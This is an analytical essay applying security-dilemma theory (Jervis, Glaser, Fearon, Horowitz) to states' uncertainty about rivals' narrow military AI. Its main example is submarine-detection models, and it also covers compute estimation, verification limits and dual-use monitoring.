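# Security dilemmas and worst-case inference about rivals' narrow AI capabilities

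## The security dilemma, misperception and narrow AI

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure and prompt them to respond. Scholars of international politics developed the idea early in the Cold War, mostly with armies, navies and nuclear missiles in mind. With artificial intelligence, much of the uncertainty is about what a rival's systems can do. For example, a state that keeps its nuclear deterrent on submarines might learn that a rival has trained an AI model to find submarines at sea, but be unable to learn how well the model works. The state can ignore a poor model, but a very good one may soon allow the rival to destroy the submarines at the start of a war, and the state would need to prepare years ahead. Preparing costs money and may frighten the rival. Meanwhile, the state has to decide what to believe about the model and how to protect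 itself without alarming the rival further.

### Where the idea comes from

Herz (1950) named the dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* and traced it to anarchy, which in this literature means only that there is no authority above the competing groups. These groups fear attack, so they gather power. Their neighbours then feel less secure and have to "prepare for the worst". Since nobody ever feels entirely safe, the competition has no natural stopping point.

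The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar view at about the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), he observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while a historian writing long after often finds two half-right parties caught in a "terrible predicament". Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, read Butterfield as saying that the irreducible part of this predicament is leaders' inability to enter into the fear they inspire in other leaders. They know their own motives are peaceful and find it hard to imagine anyone doubting it.

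The American political scientist Robert Jervis turned the idea into a detailed theory. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he pointed out that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars, while states often cannot protect themselves without alarming other states. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade, whatever Britain intended.

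Jervis described the incentives with two games in which two states each choose between restraint and arming. In the Stag Hunt, both states like joint restraint best, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each does best by arming while the other holds back. In both games, the worst outcome for a state is to hold back while its rival arms, and Jervis thought that fear of this outcome drives the security dilemma more than anything else.

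In the Stag Hunt, let G be the amount by which a state prefers joint restraint to arming alone, and let L be the harm it suffers if it holds back while the rival arms, compared with both arming. If the state believes the rival will hold back with probability p, it does better by holding back only if p is greater than L/(L + G). When L equals G, the state must be more than 50% sure of the rival's restraint. When L is nine times G, it must be more than 90% sure. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, G is negative and no level of confidence is enough. A rival capability that might leave the state disarmed raises L, so a level of trust that was previously sufficient can become insufficient even if the rival's intentions have not changed.

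American officials had this kind of argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe all but certain. They disagreed in part about how much harm the bomb, which neither country yet had, could do.

### Offence, defence and the four situations

Why, then, does the dilemma not push every pair of rivals into war? For Jervis the answer depends largely on two variables.

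One factor is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This advantage has two parts. The first is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If defence is cheaper, each response can be smaller than the move that provoked it, and an arms race dies down. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, may do better by striking first or by absorbing an attack, which determines how dangerous a crisis becomes.

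The second variable is offence-defence differentiation, meaning whether the arms that protect a state also equip it to attack. A country with forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them poses little threat to others. Where defensive and offensive arms differ, states content with the existing order (status quo states) can recognise one another, and an aggressor gives warning by building arms that only an attacker needs. Distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, is a separate problem.

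Combining the variables gives four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence need the same arms** | Doubly dangerous. Arms races are likely, and in a crisis it pays to strike first. | The dilemma operates, but status quo states can often settle on compatible levels of arms. |
| **Attack and defence need different arms** | States can arm for defence without threatening others, but aggression can succeed. Aggressors give warning. | Doubly stable. |

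Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to the top right-hand box, and that Europe before 1914 clearly resembled the top left. But the technology of the time belonged at the bottom right. Trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Leaders believed the opposite because Bismarck had won short wars with limited losses, and they armed, made alliances and planned their mobilisations on that mistaken belief. Jervis thought that if they had understood the weapons they already owned, they could have made themselves secure behind strong defences.

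What a weapon can do may remain unclear even after it has been used in a war. The first analyses of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the defence's advantage. Further study cast doubt on this, and Jervis, writing five years after the war, declined to give a firm judgment.

Missile submarines are poorly suited to hunting each other, so two states that rely on them can each build more without endangering the other's second-strike capability (nuclear forces able to survive a first attack and retaliate). As long as submarine detection works badly and neither side takes limited nuclear war seriously, the two states are in the theory's doubly stable box. If detection works very well, they move to the box where aggression can succeed. A state that cannot judge how well its rival's detection model works therefore does not know which box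 it is in.

In 1978 Jervis considered highly effective submarine detection unlikely, but the mere possibility could still prompt states to research it. A state with no wish to threaten anyone's submarines may do so to find out what a rival might achieve and to design defences against it. If it is sure of its own restraint, it will tend to assume that its research worries nobody.

### Two models of the same buildup

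In a spiral, each side reads the other's defensive response as a new threat and responds in turn. Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* presents a spiral model of war alongside a deterrence model. According to MIT OpenCourseWare course notes on the book, both models trace war to a state that adopts a policy in the false expectation that the other side will comply. In the spiral model, the state gets tough with a rival that is really afraid, which confirms the rival's fear. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor, and the state errs by looking soft. The great danger then, according to Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, is that an aggressor comes to believe that the status quo powers are weak in capability or resolve.

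Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing that clearly illustrates the reasoning behind a spiral. Secretary of State Dean Acheson, defending the treaty that created NATO, said that any nation that thought the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when no man pursues. Senator Tom Connally agreed, and compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. By this logic, any Soviet objection to the treaty would be proof of guilt and could not be evidence of fear.

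Britain made the opposite mistake in the 1930s by underestimating Germany's aims. Partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, British leaders thought Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but it was disastrous against an aggressor. Jervis uses this case to warn that people who have learned to recognize security dilemmas may see one where there is actually an aggressor.

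A rival with the submarine-finding model might also lay new underwater sensors. The sensors would be the same whether the rival was afraid or aggressive, but the spiral and deterrence models recommend opposite responses to the two motives. If the rival is afraid, perhaps of attack submarines off its own coast, the spiral model recommends restraint, reassurance and talks, and a matching detection programme would be the worst reply. If the rival hopes to remove the state's ability to retaliate, the deterrence model recommends a visible and prompt response, and restraint would invite more pressure.

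Watching the rival's conduct for longer may not help much. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) revisited the problem using newer historical evidence and found that the same hostile acts can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Which motive one identifies depends on how far back one traces the reasons for an act. Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba look at first like a product of mutual fear, but later scholarship indicates that he wanted them to put pressure on the American position in West Berlin, which is an offensive motive. Berlin in turn mattered so much largely because he wanted to keep West Germany free of nuclear weapons and prop up East Germany, which are defensive aims.

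Jervis also described a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology, shifting power or their own high demands make safety unattainable. Better understanding cannot solve this problem. A highly effective way of finding submarines might create this dilemma between two states that both depend on submarines for retaliation.

A state can partly avoid the choice by taking measures that protect it without equipping it to attack. For nuclear forces, Jervis thought a state could neutralise a rival's spending on a first strike by spending much less on protecting its own means of retaliation. Quieter submarines would be a sensible purchase whether the rival is frightened or predatory. But how much quieter they need to be depends on how well the rival can detect them, which the state does not know.

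### Honest doubt and systematic error

A spiral need not result from mistakes. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, described the security dilemma as the "rational foundation" of the spiral model, because their situation can lead two states that want only security to compete. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, similarly distinguishes spirals that arise from the security dilemma, in which a state deliberately takes precautions it knows are threatening.

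Theorists including Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd treat the difficulty such states have in explaining themselves as a problem of signalling type, where a state's type is what it fundamentally wants. In Booth and Wheeler's account of this work, a peaceful state can never convey its peacefulness with complete effectiveness, because others know that the worst remains possible. It can still convey it partially, and Jervis's second variable in effect describes when it can do so more effectively. A country that buys only defensive arms sends its neighbours a signal that an aggressor could not imitate without giving something up.

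Misperception here means systematic error, in which judgments repeatedly depart from the evidence in the same direction. The European faith in the offensive before 1914 is a likely example. So is the tendency of states, which Jervis noted, to underestimate how much they threaten others.

A hedge, meaning a costly precaution against a threat that may not exist, can prove unnecessary without anyone having misperceived the threat. Suppose an intelligence agency puts the chance that a rival's model can endanger its navy's submarines at one in five. The navy pays for a hedge, and the model turns out to be useless. If the agency's odds are right, four in five such hedges will look wasteful afterwards, and the fifth may save the deterrent. The agency would be making a systematic error if it kept putting the chance at four in five for programmes of which only one in five succeed. One wrong estimate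 is not enough to tell whether it is making that error. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) pays particular attention to the difficulty of identifying misperceptions and of showing that they affected the outbreak of a war.

The distinction matters in practice because better information reduces honest doubt but is much less likely to persuade officials who discount every reassuring report. They may even take the offer of information as a trick.

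### Doubt about intentions and doubt about capabilities

Most of the classic writing on the security dilemma is about intentions. Booth and Wheeler also include capabilities in their definition. They say decision-makers first face a dilemma of interpretation over the "motives, intentions and capabilities" of others, and then a dilemma of response, in which they choose between deterring and reassuring. But the two main sources of doubt they name both concern what the rival means to do. The first is the difficulty of telling offensive weapons from defensive ones, and the second is the impossibility of getting fully inside another leader's mind.

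That emphasis suited weapons that outsiders could see and at least roughly count. AI "escapes easy counting", as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) puts it, and current methods of measuring its capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. The paper is mainly about AI far beyond human ability, but the difficulty also applies to a detection model. Governments are likely to disagree about the balance of power, and two of them might even go to war, each expecting to win.

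Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, distinguishes uncertainty about how a rival will use a technology from uncertainty about how powerful the technology will be. In the 1930s the major powers knew in general terms what aircraft, radar and mechanised artillery could do, but they did not know how an army would use them in battle until Germany overran Poland and France. AI involves both kinds of uncertainty. Engineers can build it into tanks, submarines, command centres and supply systems, so its effect depends on how well a military integrates it with everything else, and nobody can reliably forecast its progress more than a short time ahead.

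States can overestimate or underestimate a rival's capabilities. Levy's list of links to war includes arms races and preemptive strikes, which suit a state that overestimates its rival. It also includes military overconfidence and the failure to prepare or deter, which are the errors of a state that underestimates its rival. A government that always assumes the most dangerous capability protects itself against the errors of underestimation but makes arms races and preemptive strikes more likely.

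Good relations do not remove the problem, because leaders and their aims change, as Jervis stressed, and no government can bind its successors. A state convinced that its rival wishes it no harm today may still want to know what the rival's model could do under the next government.

### What counts as narrow, and what counts as decisive

Narrow AI is built for one domain or task, such as picking submarines out of sonar recordings. Rendall and colleagues contrast it with artificial general intelligence, which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. A general model that falls short of this may still be exceptionally good at one task, such as breaking into computer networks. Such a skill is a narrow capability. It can be harder for an outsider to notice than a purpose-built system, because it doesn't require a separate programme.

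Rendall and colleagues cite Anthony Aguirre's proposal that humanity should choose not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI. That proposal would still allow specialised systems like the submarine-finding model. Even if a rival complied fully, the state with the submarines would know no more than before about how well the rival's model works.

A capability is decisive if it would let its holder win a major conflict or disarm a rival before the rival could adapt. This is a much higher bar than military usefulness. A model that helps a navy find one submarine in ten is useful but not decisive, because the other nine can still retaliate. The definition includes adaptation because a weapon's effect depends on how the rival responds. German tanks broke through the Ardennes in 1940 and France fell, but the strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Jervis quotes, judged that a properly concentrated French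 armoured reserve could have cut off the breakthrough and turned it into a disaster for Germany.

Sceptics about decisive AI mostly argue that rivals would adapt. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to pass the secret to rivals before its owner can gain much from it. These are serious arguments, and they make an AI that could disarm a rival less likely than some warnings suggest, but acting on the fear of one would still be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unfounded worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

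## Why outsiders cannot tell whether a narrow AI system is decisive

A government that fears a rival's detection model can usually see part of what went into the model but very little of what the model would do in a war, so it is hard to tell whether the fear is justified. This difficulty of judging from outside what a rival's system can do is called capability opacity.

The rival gathers inputs, mainly chips, data and skilled staff, and uses them to train a model. Its armed forces then connect the model to sensors, weapons and crews. In a war, the fielded system has some effect on an enemy who is trying to defeat it. Uncertainty grows at each stage because the same inputs can yield a good model or a poor one, a good model can end up in a badly run system, and an enemy may find a way around a system that worked perfectly in trials.

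| Stage | What a rival can often observe | What it must guess |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | Data centres, power supply, chip sales, published research | Which chips serve which project, and what secret data the programme holds |
| **Trained model** | Public releases and test scores | Skill on military data, and the strength of unreleased models |
| **Fielded system** | Ships, sensors, exercises, purchases | How well the parts work together, and how crews use them |
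| **Effect in war** | Use in earlier wars, if any | Performance against an enemy who adapts |

Analysts had to guess about missiles too, but they had much more evidence. The 1972 agreement that froze the number of US and Soviet strategic missile launchers relied on satellites to count silos and missile submarines. Each side also had to test its missiles in flight, where the other could track them by radar and pick up their radio signals. Accuracy and the number of warheads on each missile were harder to judge, but analysts could count launchers to learn the most missiles a country could fire at once. No similar limit applies to a trained model. Its owner can copy it onto every ship in a fleet at little cost, and can replace it overnight with a better version without changing anything a satellite could photograph.

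### What computing power reveals

Computing power is the input that outsiders measure best. The research group Epoch AI has tested how much they can learn about it from public material. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used commercial satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat that the site must remove. One zone had so few cooling towers that they ruled out powerful AI chips there. Four buildings elsewhere had enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. There was vapour above one cooling tower, and several fans had coloured "ghosts" in an image, which showed that they were turning.

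Cottier and Bye had to infer the rest, because satellite images don't show which chips are inside a building. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, and assumed that chips went into service four months after sale, to estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were in operation. Each 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100, the usual basis for comparison. Their central estimate for the campus was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

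The top of that interval is nearly four times the bottom, but the estimate was good enough to answer their question. The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's central figure, so even the highest estimate leaves Horinger far behind. Outsiders can also compare whole industries this way. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

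A count of domestic sites and chips leaves out the computing power a country rents abroad. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, China has remote access to about a million H100-equivalents of foreign cloud computing in 2026. That is more than all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March, about 690,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch's figures.

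A count of chips also does not show what they are used for. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that signals visible from outside can on their own show whether computing is civilian or military. Outsiders normally cannot see how even a single company splits its computing between projects. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what goes on in AI laboratories, and proposes publishing, among other things, how a laboratory divides its computing power.

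Even an outsider who knew exactly how much computing went into a model would learn less about its ability than many people assumed before December 2026, when Anthropic released some of its own figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train the company's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models could still have used more under this wording. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, reported that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish had warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some strong models.

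These were estimates of an American company that sells its models to the public and that thousands of people study. Estimates of a secret military programme are unlikely to be better. Overestimating the computation a model needs also leads analysts to underestimate countries with less computing power. An analyst who believes that a leading model takes 10^27 operations will conclude that a country without the computing power for that cannot build one, even if the true figure is below 10^26.

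Computing power is a weak guide to a rival's capabilities, partly because developers keep learning to do more with it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training about 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it about 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training was about 44 times as efficient in 2025 as in 2019. Their experiments were tiny by industrial standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to large models. But a rival could have made similar gains in secret, and counting its chips would not reveal them.

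Later training can also change a model greatly. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and learns from the results. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A model's skill also depends on how long its owner lets it work on a problem. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) note in an OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, that this makes capability harder to judge, because many tasks that are impossible at low effort become possible with enough computing power while the model works.

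Specialised models are even harder to spot because they may need little computing power to train. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. A site the size of Horinger could then perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. If a sonar model needed a thousandth as much, a cluster of 1,000 H100s, about 1% of Horinger, could train it in three days. The cluster would draw a megawatt or two and fit in an ordinary building.

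Outsiders can still infer something about a country's general models from its computing power. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a country short of chips can run fewer experiments and fewer copies of what it builds. For a sonar model, though, the scarce input is probably recordings of submarines, which are easier to hide because they fit on a shelf of hard drives.

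### From a trained model to a sunk submarine

A military still has to integrate a good model into a working force. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a force unable to absorb AI is like someone offered a feast with their jaw wired shut. Submarine detection illustrates how much a force has to absorb.

A model for finding submarines can only work with what its sensors pick up. The political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out the arguments on both sides in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026). Sensors laid in advance at chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could alert a navy to a passing submarine. But a navy would need a very large number of them, even against British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known routes. That would take better batteries and smaller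 electronics as well as better AI. Underwater drones have little room for power supplies, and communicating under water is difficult, so they would struggle to report a submarine's position in real time.

These obstacles help a worried outsider, whose navy can look for drones and for ships laying cable. A rival with a superb model and hardly any sensors is not yet a danger to anyone's submarines. But submarines serve for decades, and sensors may improve much sooner. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, and the last of the twelve Columbia-class missile submarines that the United States plans would not yet have made its first deployment. The factor of ten is a supposition, but a navy choosing a submarine design today has to judge how likely such a speedup is.

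The model also needs data about the ocean, because the sound that reaches a sensor varies with the water's temperature and saltiness, the shape of the seabed and passing ships. Horowitz describes Task Force Ocean, a US Office of Naval Research programme that set out to build oceanographic datasets and use reinforcement learning to beat human trackers. According to Pruet and colleagues, deep learning will solve a problem if success is measurable and there is enough computing power and data. Submarine hunting only partly meets these conditions, because a navy has plenty of recordings of its own boats but no labelled recordings of the rival boats that slipped past it, which are the ones it most needs to find. The model's owner may therefore be unsure how good it is.

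False alarms are a further problem, because almost all of the sea is empty. Divide an area into N patches, of which n contain a submarine. Let d be the share of submarines that the model detects, and f the share of empty patches in which it raises a false alarm. The proportion of alarms that are real is then

dn / (dn + f(N − n)).

If a model searches 10,000 patches of ocean containing four submarines, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a single sweep produces about 104 alarms, of which fewer than four are real on average. For half the alarms to be real, the model could falsely flag only about one in 2,800 empty patches. Repeated sweeps can eliminate some false alarms, but they take time. A spy who reported that the model "finds 90% of submarines" would have left out the false-alarm rate, which matters most. The owner can measure that rate in ordinary peacetime waters,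 but outsiders see only a few more or fewer patrol aircraft than usual.

After finding a submarine, a navy has to keep track of it. If the sensors lose a submarine moving at 5 knots, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 270 square kilometres after one hour, and about 9,700 after six. Even a perfect detection can be wasted if a weapon arrives late or an underwater drone has to surface before it can send its message.

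A disarming attack has to succeed against every submarine at sea, because one survivor can still destroy cities. Suppose an attack has four steps (finding the submarine, tracking it, getting a weapon to it and sinking it) and each works 90% of the time. The attack would then sink a single submarine about 66% of the time. With four submarines, if the outcomes are independent, the chance of sinking all of them is only 19%. If each step works 99% of the time, that chance rises to 85%. An outsider has almost no means of observing whether a system is 90% or 99% reliable, yet that roughly determines whether the capability is decisive or merely useful.

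The outcomes would probably not be independent. A decoy that fools the model once may fool it four times, and a breakthrough that exposes one submarine may expose the whole class. In the extreme case where all four submarines survive or sink together, the 90% system would disarm the state 90% of the time, compared with 66% if the outcomes were independent. The same published facts can support very different estimates of the danger.

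All these figures also leave out how the state that owns the submarines would respond. It could make them quieter, release decoys, play misleading sounds or change where they patrol. Fearon repeats a suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A model trained on peacetime recordings would encounter many of these countermeasures for the first time in a war.

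### What can a state test before a war?

In peacetime, a navy can test the parts of a submarine hunt by practising on its own submarines and quietly following a rival's. But it cannot rehearse sinking all of the rival's submarines within a few minutes of one another, and a disarming attack depends on that step.

Mobile missile launchers are easier to find, because satellites and drones can photograph them, but Horowitz explains why finding them may not be enough. The attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at once, pass their positions to its strike forces and hit them before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. An army can run trials against its own launchers, but it has to guess how the enemy's crews would behave once they expected an attack.

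Hacking is the easiest of the three to test. A state can run a model against copies of a rival's software and find out within hours what it can break into. The state may not need a military programme to acquire this skill, since Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, is a general model. But nuclear forces already isolate many of their control systems from outside networks, and success on a copy does not prove that an attacker could reach the real system. A trial on the real network might alert the defender, who would then fix the weakness.

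Fearon adds that a cyberattack on command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with physical strikes. He also expects hacking to make both sides less sure of their own forces, since a commander whose equipment fails may not know whether an enemy or an ordinary fault caused it. If both sides are equally unsure, that could mildly favor peace, because starting any complex operation would look riskier. An AI that let one side remove every intrusion from its own systems while disabling the other side's would have the opposite effect, but Fearon does not know whether such an AI is realistic.

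Outsiders learn even less from these trials than the states that run them. A missile test is visible from a great distance, but a trial of a sonar model looks like a routine patrol, and a hacking trial takes place inside a computer. A government that takes the absence of visible tests as a sign of a well-hidden programme is reasoning much as Team B, an American review panel, did about Soviet submarine detection in 1976.

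### The dispute over nuclear retaliation

The most important question about any of these systems is whether it could take away a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fearon's doubts that one could do so apply to attacks on states that have protected their forces.

His main reason is complexity. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time. That involves thousands of uncertain steps that depend on machines and people working as intended, and nobody can test the whole operation in advance. Better AI could improve the attacker's simulations, but they would still rest on assumptions that no one could check without a war. A leader who ordered the attack would therefore risk losing cities on an unverified estimate of its chance of success.

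Defenders also have many cheap ways to make the problem harder. They can use more decoys, move at random and isolate their command systems more thoroughly. Fearon draws here on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors may be too hard for any computer when the defender uses deception. A desperate state could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's own country. Russia's nuclear-armed Poseidon torpedo, which Fearon links to Russian worries about American missile defence, suggests that states do look for such workarounds.

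Fearon also objects to arguments that credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, he argues, there are infinitely many threats and no defence against them, so the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research immediately. He prefers to ask what even a very capable AI would struggle to do. It could not predict a general's private coin toss, for example, because it would lack the information.

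Other analysts expect AI to expose forces that are hidden today. Horowitz reports an argument that depends on combining technologies. Drones could watch mobile launchers continuously, sensors could cover chokepoints at sea, and algorithms could merge all the data in nearly real time, while conventional weapons become faster and more accurate. Horowitz finds it unclear whether this would undermine a country's ability to retaliate, but says the danger would be greater if AI and related technologies, including batteries, communications and strike weapons, advanced faster than most experts assume.

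For AI itself, that condition looks increasingly likely to be met. In a 2017 survey that Horowitz cites, the average AI researcher thought it would take about 45 years for an algorithm to do mathematical research. By February 2026, models were solving certain kinds of advanced mathematics problems, according to Pruet and colleagues. It is much less clear that batteries, underwater communications and flight times will change as fast. New designs in these areas have to be manufactured and tested at sea, however quickly an AI produces them.

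Fearon's argument is the more convincing one when the defender is a large nuclear power with several kinds of forces and time to adapt. It is weaker for a state with one submarine at sea and little else, because the attacker has to get only one sequence of steps right. It is also weaker over short periods. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds that a first strike succeeds while the target's forces stay as they are, and that the speed of the target's response would depend on politics and organisation. He expects the target to respond effectively, but its buildup could bring new dangers.

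Fearon's reasoning has another limit as reassurance for a defender. It shows why an attacker should lack confidence in a disarming strike, but the defender cannot see how confident the attacker is. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Fearon regards a planned first strike as unlikely and worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears the other may be about to strike.

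### Perceived and actual effectiveness

The attacker's beliefs may be wrong in either direction. Horowitz describes three stages that many technologies go through. The first is hype, when people think a technology works better than it does and tend to trust a machine over their own judgment, a habit known as automation bias. The second is a "trust gap", when the technology has improved but disappointed users still doubt it. The third is calibration, when people have enough experience that their expectations match its performance.

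Horowitz gives examples of both errors. In 2003, crews of American Patriot missile batteries relied too much on a system meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and they fired on their own side. Union generals in the American Civil War made the opposite mistake, preferring familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating ones that were already mature. Horowitz offers the three stages as a conceptual model and says there is still almost no evidence about AI in nuclear forces. Some technologies skip the hype. MP3 players, for instance, improved steadily, and expectations rose with them.

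Intelligence agencies that cannot test a rival's system look at how the rival behaves, for example whether it is buying more of the system or boasting about it. The model implies that this behavior can be misleading. A rival may do both during a period of hype even if the system hardly works, and during a trust gap it may neglect a system that works very well. An accurate report of what a rival's admirals think about their detection model could therefore mislead an agency about how well it works, although the report would still help predict what the admirals might try.

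How a state handles this uncertainty will depend partly on how safe it feels. Horowitz expects states confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces. He thinks this may partly explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for such uses. In 2022, the US Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. Russia, which sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional arms, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted by automation. Horowitz calls this an empirical question for the coming years.

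If he is right, a detection model could do harm even if it could not find a single submarine. A rival that could not rule out that the model worked might lose confidence in its submarines and compensate by automating its warning systems or shortening its decision times.

### What lets outsiders see more

Governments do sometimes get direct evidence about a rival's AI. The easiest case is a model with open weights, where the developer publishes the numbers that the model learned in training. A foreign government can then run the model on its own computers and test it, instead of estimating its skill from the rival's chips and electricity use. These tests show only the minimum the rival can do, because its armed forces may have trained the same model further on secret recordings, or may let it reason for much longer on each problem.

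If a developer only sells access to its model, foreign officials can test it as customers, but the developer may notice and cut them off. The product on sale may also lag behind the developer's internal models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, the charts that Anthropic published in December 2026 included three unreleased models, the newest well ahead of the company's best public one.

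Testing takes skill as well as access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes leading AI systems' performance as uneven and dependent on context, and urges government agencies to learn to check claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances. Because performance is uneven, a foreign model that does poorly on general tests might still be excellent at a narrow task such as sorting sonar recordings. Testers would find out only if they had suitable recordings and thought to run the test.

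Espionage could provide evidence about the later stages of the chain. A thief who stole a copy of a detection model could test it, but only on the data the thief had. The rival's own trial results would be more useful, because they might include the false-alarm rate and how long the navy can hold a track. But those results would reflect any mistakes the rival made about its own system, and an intelligence agency may suspect the rival of planting the results. A spy also cannot report how the system performs against countermeasures that nobody has used yet.

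Use in war tests everything together, and it provides the best available evidence of whether crews can use a system under fire. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russian advances, and any government could study both wars. But such evidence needs careful interpretation, as the changing verdicts on the missiles of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war showed, and the results depend on who the enemy was. A navy might show that its detection model works against a small country's diesel submarines and still not know how well the model would work against quieter nuclear-powered ones in the open ocean.

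## Civilian AI programmes that could serve the military

A model built to find submarines has a clear military purpose, but outsiders cannot tell what much other AI is for. Suppose a company trains a model to pick out faint objects in underwater recordings and sells it to firms that survey the seabed for wind farms. With some extra training, the same model might help a navy find submarines. The company may have no such plans, but a foreign government cannot be sure of that, and it has the same doubt about every other firm with similar skills.

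Nearly every technology has civilian and military uses, so dual use alone explains little about which technologies states agree to control. States have let foreign inspectors into nuclear plants, for example, but they have never agreed to limit lorries, which armies also need.

### What monitoring requires and what it gives away

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two properties of a technology help explain such differences. One of them, distinguishability, determines how much monitoring a state needs before it can trust that a rival's civilian programme is civilian. It depends on whether military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development and deployment, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other.

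The amount of sensitive information that monitoring reveals depends on integration, meaning how widely a state's armed forces and civilian economy use a technology. An inspector who checks a factory for armed drones might also learn how the country makes its other drones, which could help an enemy choose targets or a competitor copy designs. States therefore face a transparency-security trade-off, because information that proves compliance may also expose weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman described this trade-off in 2020.

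The two properties give four combinations.

| | Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970. States need little extra monitoring, and inspectors learn little about other forces. | Nuclear fuel production. States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. |
| **Many uses** | Warships. Inspections would give a lot away, but states can check from a distance. | Space technology since 1970. States need intrusive inspections and will not accept them. |

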